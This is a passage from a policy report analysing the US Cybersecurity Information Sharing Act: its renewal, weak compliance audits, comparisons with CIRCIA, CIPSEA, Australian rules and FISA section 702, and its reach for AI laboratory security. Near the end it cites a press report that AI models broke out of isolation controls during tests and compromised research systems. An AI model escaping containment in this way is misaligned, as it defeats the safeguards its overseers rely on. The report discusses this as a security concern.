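Business groups have tried to get around the committee by using the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a multi-year renewal in a September 2025 letter on that year's bill. On November 1, 2026, 35 groups asked the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees to put a ten-year extension into the new bill. They argued that AI systems now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders need legal certainty. Only the House version contains the extension, so the outcome depends on negotiations between the two chambers. Paul has objected to this approach before.

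Critics and supporters also disagree about whether the Act should expire at all. A deadline is supposed to make Congress reconsider a law that affects privacy. CNAS argues that the deadline has instead produced uncertainty without reform, and that Congress could review a permanent law through hearings and amendments. The record since 2025 mostly supports this. The deadlines have drawn attention to a dispute over social media, and much less to the crime list and the other parts of the use limit that troubled critics in 2015. But a permanent law would leave those critics little leverage, since Congress rarely reopens a law that industry and the executive branch both like.

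Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to update the Act for AI. Different legislators may do that work. Peters is retiring, and Starks notes that a reshuffle of committee leaders in 2027 could change the Act's prospects.

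## What reviews of compliance have found

Because individuals cannot sue under the Act over misuse of their data, the use limit depends heavily on auditors.

### Who checks, and what they must measure

Every two years, the inspectors general of the seven appropriate federal entities must report jointly to Congress on how the government has carried out the Act. Each office reviews its own agency, and the Intelligence Community's Office of the Inspector General (IC OIG) compiles the results. Congress also ordered a single report on privacy from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on its behalf. Some inspectors general also publish separate audits. The DHS office has reviewed AIS several times, and Treasury OIG (2026) published an audit of that department's threat sharing in April 2026.

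Section 1506 of the U.S. Code requires each joint report to cover:

- whether agencies' policies for sharing indicators are sufficient, including their rules for removing unrelated personal information
- whether agencies classified shared data properly, and how many security clearances they authorized for sharing with companies
- what the government did with shared data, including whether later uses and disclosures were appropriate
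- how many indicators and defensive measures passed through the DHS system
- any unrelated personal information that somebody shared in breach of the Act
- how many times, according to the Attorney General, an agency used shared data to prosecute a listed offense
- the effect on people's privacy and civil liberties, including the number of notices about personal information left in by mistake, and whether the government did enough to reduce any harm
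- inappropriate barriers to sharing among agencies

Much of this review concerns whether sharing works well. The Act does not require anyone to count the investigations or intelligence operations that used shared data, or the times a regulator consulted it. An auditor who found that one of these uses was improper should report it, but the Act does not specifically tell auditors to look for improper uses.

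The duty to report may also end with the Act. In September 2025, DHS OIG described the duty as running until the Act's then-current expiry date. The survival clause arguably preserves the duty for data that companies have already shared, but the clause does not mention audits. If the Act expired for good on December 11, 2026, agencies would still hold millions of restricted indicators, and it would be unclear whether anyone had to check how the agencies used them.

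### The December 2025 report

The latest joint report, which IC OIG issued in December 2025, covers 2023 and 2024. The inspectors general concluded that all seven agencies had used and passed on shared data appropriately, and they made no recommendations. Officials at all seven said that activities under the Act had not harmed anyone's privacy or civil liberties.

The auditors read policies and interviewed officials about how their agencies shared, received and used data. They also tested examples "as needed", but the report does not give how many they tested. The Defense and Treasury offices followed the government's full auditing standards, and the Justice Department's office followed the principles behind them. The other four offices used separate, more flexible standards for inspections and evaluations.

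For its separate audit, DHS OIG tested 34 indicators and defensive measures, 17 from each year. By then, more than 11 million had passed through AIS. The auditors chose the items by judgment, not at random, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often something went wrong. They also asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, none of them a federal agency.

The inspectors general counted a use as appropriate if an agency applied the information to its "intended purpose of mitigating a threat". This standard is narrower than the Act's list of permitted uses, which also allows the FBI to use an indicator in an espionage case. It also shaped their report, which describes how the Commerce Department loaded indicators into its security software and how the Treasury searched its networks for signs of the same attackers, but not whether FBI agents opened cases from shared data.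 For the Defense Department, where the review covered eight components including the NSA, the finding on use is a single sentence saying that several of them used and disseminated data from other federal agencies. The published account would not show whether the NSA had used the hospital's report of a software flaw to break into a foreign trade ministry.

The four agencies that rely on their own policies are Defense, Energy, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Their inspectors general found those policies sufficient, and Energy saw no significant difference between its guidance and the government-wide documents. The Act requires agencies to handle shared data in accordance with the government-wide privacy guidelines and does not offer equivalent policies as an alternative, though the use of separate policies is less worrying if their contents really match.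 The arrangement also makes reform harder, because if DHS and the Justice Department set a maximum retention period, officials at the four agencies might go on following policies that lacked it.

The finding on personal information has a more basic weakness. Congress asked whether companies had sent the government unrelated personal details in breach of the Act, but according to IC OIG, officials answered that their agencies had not shared such details. An agency that had received a customer's medical record and kept it could truthfully give that answer. Officials also said they had received no notices about a failure to remove personal information.

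The report is more informative about what companies get from the government. DHS authorized security clearances for 256 people in private companies in 2023 and 396 in 2024, while the FBI handled 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024. But CISA shared no classified indicators in 2024 because it had decided that the results did not justify the cost in technology and staff. A Treasury security center said it had received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active.

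### The missing count of prosecutions

The Act requires only one figure on how the police use shared data, the number of prosecutions, and the Justice Department does not collect it. Officials told the auditors that crediting a case *solely* to information shared under the Act "is not measurable", because evidence may come from several sources.

But the Act calls for the number of times an agency used shared information to prosecute a listed offense, whether or not the case rested on it alone. If prosecutors used a bank's indicator, two search warrants and a confession to convict a hacker, the case should count once. The officials are more persuasive about leads, because an investigator may see the same internet address in an AIS feed, a commercial database and a victim's logs, and may not remember which came first. But the department could tag data from AIS when it arrives and require agents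 to note when they rely on it. The resulting count would be imperfect but more useful than none.

The department has given much the same answer since the first joint report, Intelligence Community OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2017). It repeated the objection in 2019, and in 2021 officials said they were not tracking the number. Apparently no inspector general has recommended that they start. A footnote on the relevant offenses in both the 2019 and 2021 reports mentions threats to minors and offenses arising from threats of serious economic harm, but leaves out hacking, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

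According to the 2025 report, senior prosecutors who review computer-intrusion cases generally could not recall any in which information shared under the Act had served as evidence. This makes it less likely that prosecutors regularly use such data at trial, and it weakens the fear in 2015 that the Act would lead to many prosecutions. But these prosecutors review hacking cases, and the list also covers leaks, identity fraud and trade secrets. An indicator is also more likely to help an agent decide whose records to seek at the start of a case than to serve as evidence, and the prosecutor might never know about it.

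### Earlier reviews

Earlier reviews used weaker methods. For the 2017 report, the inspectors general sent their agencies a questionnaire and compiled the answers. Several agencies judged their own policies sufficient because the policies did not slow down sharing, but that does not show whether the policies protected anyone. The Commerce Department considered any use of threat information appropriate if it "enhanced situational awareness".

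The offices did not agree on whether the report should cover only information that agencies receive through AIS or also information they receive by other means. Most covered both. The NSA reported only on AIS and the rest of the DHS portal, because it believed the Act applied to nothing else. On that reading, information that a company emailed directly to the NSA would fall outside both the review and the use limit. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice read the Act as covering direct sharing too.

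GAO's one required report, *Cybersecurity* (2018), compared the government-wide procedures and guidelines with eight provisions of the Act and with the eight fair information practice principles. GAO also interviewed officials, and found that the agencies had met every requirement. A review of documents like this one can be fairly easy to satisfy. For example, GAO counted the principle of individual participation as addressed, even though the guidelines give no say to people whose details are part of a threat.

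A year later, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2019) found that five of eight Defense Department components had insufficient policies. These five had replaced the privacy guidelines with their own rules, which lacked the Act's requirements for protecting and removing personal information or for telling others that something they had sent was not a threat.

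The next review, the Intelligence Community OIG's *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2021), found that four Defense components still failed. Two of them had no procedure for telling people that the government had shared their personal information. The Commerce Department also failed, partly because it had no guidance on removing unrelated personal details. For DHS and the Justice Department, the auditors relied on GAO's earlier finding that those departments' documents were sufficient.

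By Intelligence Community OIG's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023), every agency passed.

| Joint report | Years covered | Agencies without sufficient policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2016 | Two Defense components identified no policies |
| 2019 | 2017 and 2018 | Five Defense components |
| 2021 | 2019 and 2020 | Commerce and four Defense components |
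| 2023 | 2021 and 2022 | None |
| 2025 | 2023 and 2024 | None |

The inspectors general deserve credit for the trend. They found gaps that GAO's document review had not reported, named the offices responsible, and later found that the gaps had closed. They were less successful at checking what those offices did with the data. In 2019, some Defense components had kept no record of the indicators they received, so the auditors tested whatever information the components had passed on, whether it came from outside or from the components' own networks. Those tests cannot establish whether anyone misused a company's report.

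Some of the favorable ratings also hide mixed results. In 2021, the Defense Department got a "yes" for sharing data in a timely, adequate and appropriate manner. According to a footnote, one component, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had not shared data in a timely or appropriate manner, and Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency had given the auditors no samples. Congress received fuller versions of the 2019 and 2021 reports, one of them classified, so its members may know more than the public.

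The NSA's early record is clean for a simpler reason. According to the Intelligence Community OIG, NSA officials said the agency did not successfully load AIS data into its main databases until March 2019, so it could hardly have misused that feed before then. The first two joint reports therefore provide no real test of the agency that most worried privacy advocates.

In July 2025, with the Act about to expire, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reported to Congress that agencies had met the Act's requirements and that the Act had improved sharing. It summarized GAO's earlier work and the joint reports, so it adds little independent support to them.

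### How much passes through AIS

Any judgment about misuse depends on how much data the government received and how sensitive it was. The best figures come from DHS OIG.

| Year | AIS participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
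| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

*CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* (FedScoop) reported that participation fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022, and the volume of data fell by 93 percent. Volume fell mainly because one federal agency, which had been supplying about 9 million items, stopped. The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single source, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal one. It added more than 4 million items to each, so the annual total may count many indicators twice.

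Participants in AIS can receive data without sharing any, and most companies have done only that. In June 2019, more than 250 organizations could receive data from AIS, but only four federal and six non-federal organizations were using it to share data, according to the Intelligence Community OIG. The Act's protections for sharing through AIS have therefore directly mattered to very few firms.

Data also reached the agencies unevenly. DHS received almost ten times as much in 2024 as in 2023, while the number of items the Justice Department received fell from about 184,000 to 123,000. The joint report does not explain the difference. The Commerce Department did not track how many items it received, and had not done so in 2019 or 2021 either.

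Agencies have complained about the quality of the data for years. DHS OIG (2020) and DHS OIG (2022) both found that CISA had met the Act's basic requirements but needed to improve the quality of the data it shared. Many indicators were just addresses, with no explanation of why they were dangerous or whether they still were. Intelligence Community OIG noted that one Treasury center stopped taking the feed in early 2020 because it was not useful. CISA has since added a score that lets participants filter out doubtful indicators, but in the 2025 report Commerce still said that many lacked context.

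### How far to trust a clean record

Five joint reports have found no misuse of shared data and no known harm to privacy. Agencies may have obeyed the rules, since no published review contains evidence that they broke them and a large, deliberate program of misuse would have required many officials to stay silent for years. But the reports would likely have found the same thing even if the use limit had little effect on anyone's behavior.

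One reason is that AIS carries mostly internet addresses and file signatures. The use limit matters when an agency holds information it would like to use but may not, and that rarely happens with such data. It would happen much more often with the architecture firm's office chat, or with a detailed account of the weak points in an AI laboratory's network. Companies may send that kind of information by email or give it to the FBI in person, and the reviews contain far less about those channels than about AIS.

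The other reason is that these methods would probably miss misuse if it happened. An official who has broken the rules is unlikely to volunteer it in an interview. Testing indicators for personal details can reveal a failure to remove them, but not what an analyst did with an indicator afterward. About 45 million items passed through AIS from 2017 to 2024, and agencies reported receiving no notice of a failure to remove unrelated personal information. The standard fields and the DHS filter may have caught every mistake, but it seems at least as likely that some personal details got through and nobody looked for them, since agencies may assume that DHS has already checked.

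Auditors could test compliance better by picking a sample of FBI investigations, including some into crimes that are not on the Act's list of permitted uses, and tracing how each one began. They could do the same with a regulator's enforcement cases, or search the NSA's records for vulnerabilities that companies had reported. Agencies would have to log who searched the shared data and why. The review would also cost more than interviews, and parts of it would have to stay classified. But without some such check, an inspector general can confirm that an agency has a rule against misuse but know very little about whether its staff follow it.

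The reviews do contain evidence on whether the Act's promises reassure companies. In 2017, Justice Department officials said that some firms feared business and regulatory consequences of cooperating with law enforcement, and that others worried about antitrust law. The department reported both fears again in 2025, although the Act has a regulatory bar and an antitrust exemption meant to remove them. In 2021, Treasury officials said that companies held back because they did not understand how agencies use and protect what they receive. These are officials' impressions, not a survey of companies. Still, they suggest that a legal limit does not create much trust by itself, particularly when nobody can show a skeptical company how agencies have used the data.

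### Sanctions and whistleblowers

The Act requires agencies to have sanctions for staff who knowingly and willfully break its rules, and auditors have mainly checked whether written policies include them. In 2019 and 2021, the inspectors general checked whether some agencies' substitute policies provided for sanctions, and GAO noted that the government-wide procedures did. The 2025 joint report does not mention anyone being punished, which is what one would expect if it found no violations.

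"Knowingly and willfully" also sets a high standard. An FBI agent who opened a drug case from the architecture firm's chat could say he thought the file came from an informant. If the agency had not marked the data, that would be hard to disprove.

Because the records contain so little, a colleague who saw the misuse may be the best source of evidence. Section 1507(b) of Title 6 of the U.S. Code provides that nothing in the Act limits disclosures protected by existing whistleblower laws. It names the laws that protect federal employees who report illegality or abuse, people who give information to Congress, and members of the military and the intelligence agencies. It creates no new protection and offers no reward. An NSA analyst who learned that colleagues were exploiting the hospital's software flaw could go to an inspector general or, through the proper channels, to the congressional intelligence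 committees, but she could not safely disclose a classified operation to a newspaper. The intelligence community's inspector general also runs a hotline open to contractors and the public, but an outsider would seldom know enough to use it.

### Remedies against the government

Congress must consent before anyone can sue the federal government for money, and the Act contains no such consent. The options a company or an individual has under general law depend on how the agency misused the data.

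A company is in the best position if a regulator acts against it openly. Suppose the pipeline company's federal regulator fined it based on the company's own report to DHS. The company could cite the regulatory bar in its defense. It could also ask a court to cancel the fine under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside final agency decisions that are contrary to law. It would have to show that the regulator had used the report, and it could not get compensation for harm to its reputation.

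That route is much less useful when an agency misuses information without making a final decision that a court could set aside. This is probably the case when an official reads an AI laboratory's report and then hints that its weaknesses might become public, when an analyst keeps an indicator too long, or when an agency passes it to the wrong office. The laboratory could complain to the inspector general, who can investigate and recommend discipline but cannot order the agency to pay compensation or stop the misuse.

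A criminal defendant, such as the employee who arranged the cocaine sale, could ask a judge to exclude the chat and any evidence it led to. He would probably lose unless the agents had also carried out an unlawful search, because courts usually exclude evidence when the government violated the Constitution or when a statute requires it.

The engineer whose medical details reached seven agencies has the least recourse, because the Act offers at most a notice and no way to make the agencies delete the file. Some other federal laws provide damages or criminal penalties when officials misuse information, but those laws have their own conditions. A company that negotiated its own terms may be better off than one that relied on the Act alone, because it can generally sue the government for breaking a contract.

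## Use limits in other laws on shared information

Other laws restrict what officials may do with information that companies or citizens give them, and some carry stronger penalties than the Act. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies to report attacks and ransom payments to CISA. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that owners of dams, power plants and similar facilities volunteer. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), also from 2002, covers answers to federal statistical surveys. In November 2024, Australia adopted "limited use" rules for information that firms give its cyber agencies about an attack.

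The table also includes section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which concerns surveillance rather than voluntary sharing. Unlike the other laws, it has a long public record of officials breaking a limit and overseers catching them.

| Law | What it covers | Permitted uses | Who holds the data | Penalty for misuse | How misuse comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act (2015) | Indicators and defensive measures that companies volunteer | Listed security, safety and criminal purposes | Seven agencies and those they share with | Agency discipline | Inspectors general report every two years |
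| Incident-reporting law (2022) | Reports of attacks and ransom payments | Much the same list, with more crimes | CISA and other federal agencies | None in the section on use | No specific method |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act (2002) | Non-public security information that owners volunteer | Protecting infrastructure, any criminal case, oversight by Congress | DHS and those it shares with | Up to a year in prison and loss of office, for disclosure | Users must report suspected violations |
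| CIPSEA (2002) | Survey answers given under a promise of confidentiality | Statistics only, unless the respondent consents | The statistical agency and its agents | Up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, for disclosure | Mainly the agency's own controls |
| Australia's rules (2024) | What a firm volunteers about an attack | Listed security, intelligence and policing purposes, but not civil enforcement against the firm | Two cyber agencies and those they share with | Mainly secrecy offenses | An outside inspector-general reviews the main agency |
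| Section 702 | Foreigners' messages, including those with Americans | Searches for foreign intelligence, with narrow exceptions | Four intelligence and police agencies | Suspended access, discipline, and criminal penalties for some disclosures | Search logs, Justice Department review and a court |

### The 2022 incident-reporting law

Congress copied much of the Act's list of permitted uses into the 2022 law. The U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* lets agencies use a report "solely for" purposes that closely follow the Act's, but its crime clause is wider, covering the Act's offenses and any offense arising out of the reported attack. If a hospital chain reports that it paid a ransom, agents may use the report to find whoever laundered the money, although the Act's list does not mention money laundering. The clause may also cover offenses by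 the company's own staff, since an executive who lied to investors about the attack arguably committed an offense that arose out of it.

The 2022 law also bars anyone from using the report as evidence in a court or before a regulator, a protection that the Act lacks. The same rule covers documents that the company wrote only to prepare the report. Prosecutors can treat the report as a lead, but they must prove their case from other evidence, such as server logs, bank records or witnesses. Outsiders can check compliance with this rule much more easily than they can check what an agent reads, because a prosecutor who offered the report at trial would do so in front of the defendant's lawyer.

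The regulatory bar in the 2022 law is broader than the Act's in one respect, because it covers a company's "activities" and not just its lawful ones. It can therefore protect a company that broke a rule. But it applies only to information that the government obtained "solely" through a report to CISA, and it does not apply if the regulator lets companies meet its own reporting rule by reporting to CISA. If the pipeline regulator allowed this, a company would file one report instead of two, but the regulator could use that report to begin an enforcement case. The regulator would still have to prove the case with other evidence. The 2022 law also repeats the Act's exception for using reports to inform new security regulations.

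The use limit is partly a reward for reporting on time, because a company that ignores the duty to report can lose much of this protection. CISA may then demand the facts by subpoena and, under section 681d, pass what it learns to prosecutors or regulators for enforcement.

The U.S. Code also requires CISA's director to develop principles for when and how to share vulnerabilities that companies report, in line with common industry practice. The Act has no such requirement.

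Section 681e is weak on enforcement because it provides no penalty for an official who misuses a report and no audit of how agencies use reports. The Act is slightly stronger. The U.S. Code requires its procedures to include sanctions and "audit capabilities", though that phrase could mean anything from a full record of every search to a list of incoming files.

### Two laws that make disclosure a crime

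A company must attach a written statement claiming protection under the 2002 infrastructure law. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* then exempts the submission, including the company's identity, from public-records requests. Agencies need the company's written consent to use the information directly in a civil lawsuit or for purposes unrelated to protecting infrastructure.

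The exception for crime is much wider than the Act's, because it covers the investigation or prosecution of any criminal act. If a dam operator's security report reveals that a manager took a bribe to skip an inspection, the FBI may use the report to prosecute him. The Act probably would not allow that if the same fact had come through the DHS portal.

An official who knowingly discloses protected infrastructure information without authority faces up to a year in prison and must be fired. But the offense covers only disclosure. An official who read about the dam's weak points and pressed the operator for a favor, without telling anyone else, might break other laws but not this one. The operator could not sue under the 2002 law either, because Congress expressly declined to create that right.

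CIPSEA has the simplest limit of the group. An agency that collects survey answers solely for statistics and under a promise of confidentiality may use them only to describe or analyze groups without identifying the members. Regulators and police may not use an identifiable answer for their own purposes unless the respondent consents. Willfully disclosing answers to a person or agency not entitled to them is a felony, so a government statistician who gave the FBI one factory's answers could go to prison. The 2015 Act, by contrast, requires DHS to send a factory's indicators to the Justice Department.

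This limit is easier to keep than the Act's because a statistical agency does not prosecute or license anyone, so its staff have few reasons to misuse what they hold. They also do not have to decide whether a threat is specific enough or whether an investigation protects computers. The penalty explains little of the difference. But a cyber defender has to act on individual cases, and a statistical agency that learned from a survey that spies were inside one bank could not simply alert the FBI. The CIPSEA model could suit a narrower job, such as counting how often attackers exploit each kind of flaw.

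Neither law seems to have produced a well-known prosecution. That could mean the threat of prison deters violations, or that nobody has looked closely enough to find one.

### Australia's limited-use rules

Australia faced the same problem that Congress had faced in 2015, with officials complaining that firms under attack consulted their lawyers before asking the government for help. Parliament responded with two sets of rules. Amendments to the Intelligence Services Act cover the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is the country's electronic spy agency and its main cyber defender. The Cyber Security Act 2024 covers the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who organizes the government's response to major attacks.

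Both agencies may pass on information that a firm volunteers, but only for listed purposes, which include helping the firm respond, protecting national security and supporting police and intelligence work. Agencies may not use the information to investigate or punish the firm's breach of a civil or regulatory law, though this limit does not cover criminal investigations. Courts generally may not admit the information as evidence against the firm.

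The rules do not give the firm immunity for the breach. As with the freight company's emails, the limit covers only the copy of the information that was shared. If a retailer's poor security exposed its customers' details, the privacy regulator cannot use what the retailer told ASD, but it can still demand the retailer's own records and bring a case.

The main difference from the American design is that Australian firms can report directly to ASD, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, whereas Congress kept the NSA from running a portal. The Australian rules seem to restrict mostly what ASD passes on, and they leave it considerable room to use the information in its own work. They may reassure a firm that fears regulators, but not one that fears ASD. An independent Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can examine ASD's records. The rules are only two years old, too new to show whether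 agencies will follow them when a large firm has plainly broken the law.

### The right to sue that Congress dropped

Congress came close to letting companies and individuals enforce the use limit themselves. CISPA, the earlier House bill, would have made the United States liable to anyone harmed when an agency intentionally or willfully broke the bill's rules on using, disclosing or protecting shared data. The injured person could have recovered the greater of actual damages or $1,000, plus legal costs. The House Intelligence Committee announced the provision in April 2012 in response to privacy objections, but the bill did not pass the Senate. The two House bills of 2015 contained similar provisions, which were left out of the Act.

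The $1,000 minimum would have mattered because the harm from a loss of privacy is hard to measure in money. The engineer whose medical details reached seven agencies might have lost no money. But to collect it, the engineer would have had to find out about the violation and prove that it was willful. CISPA also required suits to be filed within two years of the violation, not of its discovery, so an agency that kept its misuse secret for two years would have owed nothing. In a case about intelligence work, the government could also have asked the judge to exclude classified evidence.

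A right to sue might still have improved compliance before anyone won a case. Lawyers for an agency that can be sued want records showing that its staff behaved properly, and auditors could use those records too. Without such records, the right would mostly have helped people who learned of misuse by luck or from a whistleblower.

### How overseers caught the FBI

Section 702 let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The collection also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff may search the data for an American's name or email address, but the search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that aim, and rest on specific facts that make success reasonably likely. Until 2024, they could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

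The Justice Department's National Security Division regularly reviews FBI searches. For several years reviewers found no significant problems, but from about 2016 the division saw a sharp rise in improper searches, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many agents misunderstood the standard. Some ran "batch jobs" that searched for many terms at once, so one error could produce many violations. *FISA Section 702* (2026), by the legal advocacy group Brennan Center, lists baseless searches for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

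The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to approve the program's procedures every year. If it was dissatisfied with the government's compliance, it could limit or end the government's authority to use section 702, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026). In 2018, the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents carried them out, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It objected to repeated improper searches and poor records of searches for Americans. The next year the FBI began requiring agents to record a justification, but reviewers still found serious violations in 2020 and 2021.

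Later changes were more effective. The FBI set its systems to leave section 702 data out of searches unless an agent chose to include it, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In April 2024, Congress required approval from a supervisor or lawyer before nearly every search for an American, and told the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days. Congress also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

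The number of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet. In the first year after the 2024 law, the National Security Division reviewed about 9,089 searches and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 did not meet the search standard itself, including 37 with typing errors and 18 in which the agent lacked enough facts. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the division's judgments rather than rechecking individual searches. It cautioned that one good year did not prove the problem was over.

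That caution was sensible, because a log records only what the system treats as a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes an FBI tool that let agents pick a name from a list of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The National Security Division eventually decided that each such selection was a search. But it had no historical data to judge whether those searches were proper, and the FBI switched the tool off. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the official totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore incomplete and the true compliance rate is unknown. This criticism of the totals is fair, but the searches that the FBI did log still improved.

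The problem may also be continuing. In a March 2026 ruling, the court objected to other tools for sorting through the data, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites a *New York Times* report. The Brennan Center, also citing press accounts, writes that the FBI, the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) have all used such tools. The court still approved the program for another year.

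The same 2025 opinion describes a coding error that stopped the FBI's system from deleting some messages on schedule, so that it kept about 72 million items past their retention limit. Staff opened 130,514 of these items after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could report these figures because the rules set a date for deletion and the system recorded who opened what. An auditor would have much less to measure against under the Act's privacy guidelines, which let each agency choose its own retention period.

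Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but court orders already in force remain in effect until they expire, under the old rules and the court's oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can probably continue until March 17, 2027. The duty to audit every search for an American was already due to end by April 20, 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, reports that as of November 18 Congress had not decided whether to revive the law through the annual defense bill. Civil-liberties groups want any renewal to require a warrant or other court order before agents search for Americans' messages.

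### What made the violations visible

Logs, rather than criminal penalties, exposed the FBI's violations, because they gave someone outside the investigating team a record to check. Reviewers found the 127 improper searches by reading records, while FBI field offices reported only four others. An audit that relied on interviews would probably have missed most of the 127. The reviews of the Act, which rely heavily on interviews and written policies, have found no misuse.

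The reviewers also checked whether the logs were accurate. In one set of reviews, they looked at 10,667 searches that agents had labeled as not involving Americans and found that 64 did. An agency that logged only the searches its staff considered sensitive would have missed these.

A log is of little use to outsiders if nobody can act on it or publish the results. The surveillance court could refuse approval, and the government has released redacted versions of many of the court's opinions. But release can take months, and the March 2026 opinion is still secret. Congress would have to create a comparable reviewer for voluntary sharing, because the surveillance court's role comes largely from the Fourth Amendment, which probably gives a company little protection for information it chose to hand over.

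Close supervision also has drawbacks. FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that agents might be skipping searches they should run and missing threats as a result. Some of them blamed "audit fatigue", according to Just Security. Cyber defenders who had to get a lawyer's approval before checking an internet address would lose time they may not have during an attack. Logging each check for later review would slow them much less.

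All this rests on one well-documented but unusual case. Section 702 concerns secret surveillance on a huge scale, which attracts more scrutiny than threat reports or surveys do. The FBI also improved its logs partly because it had been caught, so violations helped prompt the good records that were then used to find violations. Scrutiny did not make the FBI comply quickly, since serious violations continued for about three years after the court's 2018 ruling. Statistical agencies may have obeyed CIPSEA far more faithfully than the FBI obeyed section 702, but there is no comparable public record to check.

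## How much of AI laboratory defense the law would cover

All of these laws restrict what officials do with information. An AI laboratory facing a foreign intelligence service would want information, but it might also want background checks on its engineers, specialists to test its defenses, or officials to work directly on its systems during an attack. The Act's use limit covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so it would not apply to much of this help.

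### What a laboratory is up against

The usual scale for laboratory security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, a research institute. It has five levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 can keep out amateurs, and level 3 can cope with criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of detailed requirements for level 5, defines that level as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The RAND team identified 38 distinct ways to attack a laboratory's weights, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

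Laboratories do not publish the level they have reached, and the public evidence is thin. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, but expected laboratories to increasingly confine the weights to data centers. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised parts of the company's research systems and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A laboratory whose models can break out of a test is unlikely to be at level 5. The Act could cover a report of such an escape, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat does not require a human attacker.

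Spies may also want to know how a laboratory trains its models. RAND later applied the five levels to this know-how, which it considers far harder to contain than weights. A laboratory can keep its weights in one guarded place, but its training methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Officials who come to protect the weights will probably see the methods too.

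### Six kinds of help

The table lists the help a laboratory might want, from least to most intrusive.

| Help | What officials would learn | Does the use limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the government | Little, unless the laboratory replies | Only to indicators in the reply |
| Attack data from the laboratory | Addresses, malware, methods of attack, software flaws | Yes |
| Vetting of staff | Employees' finances, families and foreign contacts | No |
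| Security testing | Weak points in the laboratory's defenses | Unclear for flaws that officials find themselves |
| Government monitoring of the network | Messages, files and research data passing through it | Mostly no |
| Officials working inside the systems | Potentially everything, including the weights | Mostly no |

A laboratory that only receives a warning gives the government no information for the use limit to restrict. If its security team replies that the hostile address in the warning also appears in the laboratory's logs, that reply is an indicator, and the limit applies to it as to any other attack data.

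The Act's definitions hardly cover staff vetting. An engineer's gambling debts are not a threat or a vulnerability in the Act's sense, because they are neither an action on an information system nor a weakness in hardware, software or procedures. If the engineer starts copying weights at night, the logs of the copying are an indicator, and the engineer's name may be too. But the file that investigators compiled when the laboratory hired the engineer stays outside the Act. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would have a federal board develop methods for laboratories to assess risks from their own staff. The government would then get less personal information than if it did the vetting itself.

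Security testing is harder to classify. If the laboratory's own staff find a flaw and report it, the report is an indicator. If government testers find the flaw, it is debatable whether anyone has "provided" it to the government, and the use limit covers only information that has been provided. The laboratory could argue that it provided the information by letting the testers in. It could also ask the testers for their findings and then report selected flaws under the Act. But the testers would still know what they had found, and an agency could say it was using their knowledge rather than the report.

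Section 1503 of the U.S. Code authorizes private entities, not the government, to monitor a company's network. A government sensor on a laboratory's network would need another legal basis, and most of what it collected would describe ordinary work rather than threats. The laboratory could instead hire a security company to watch the network and forward only the indicators to the government. The government would see less, but the use limit would cover most of what it saw. This would work less well if the sensor depended on classified knowledge that the government would not give the security company.

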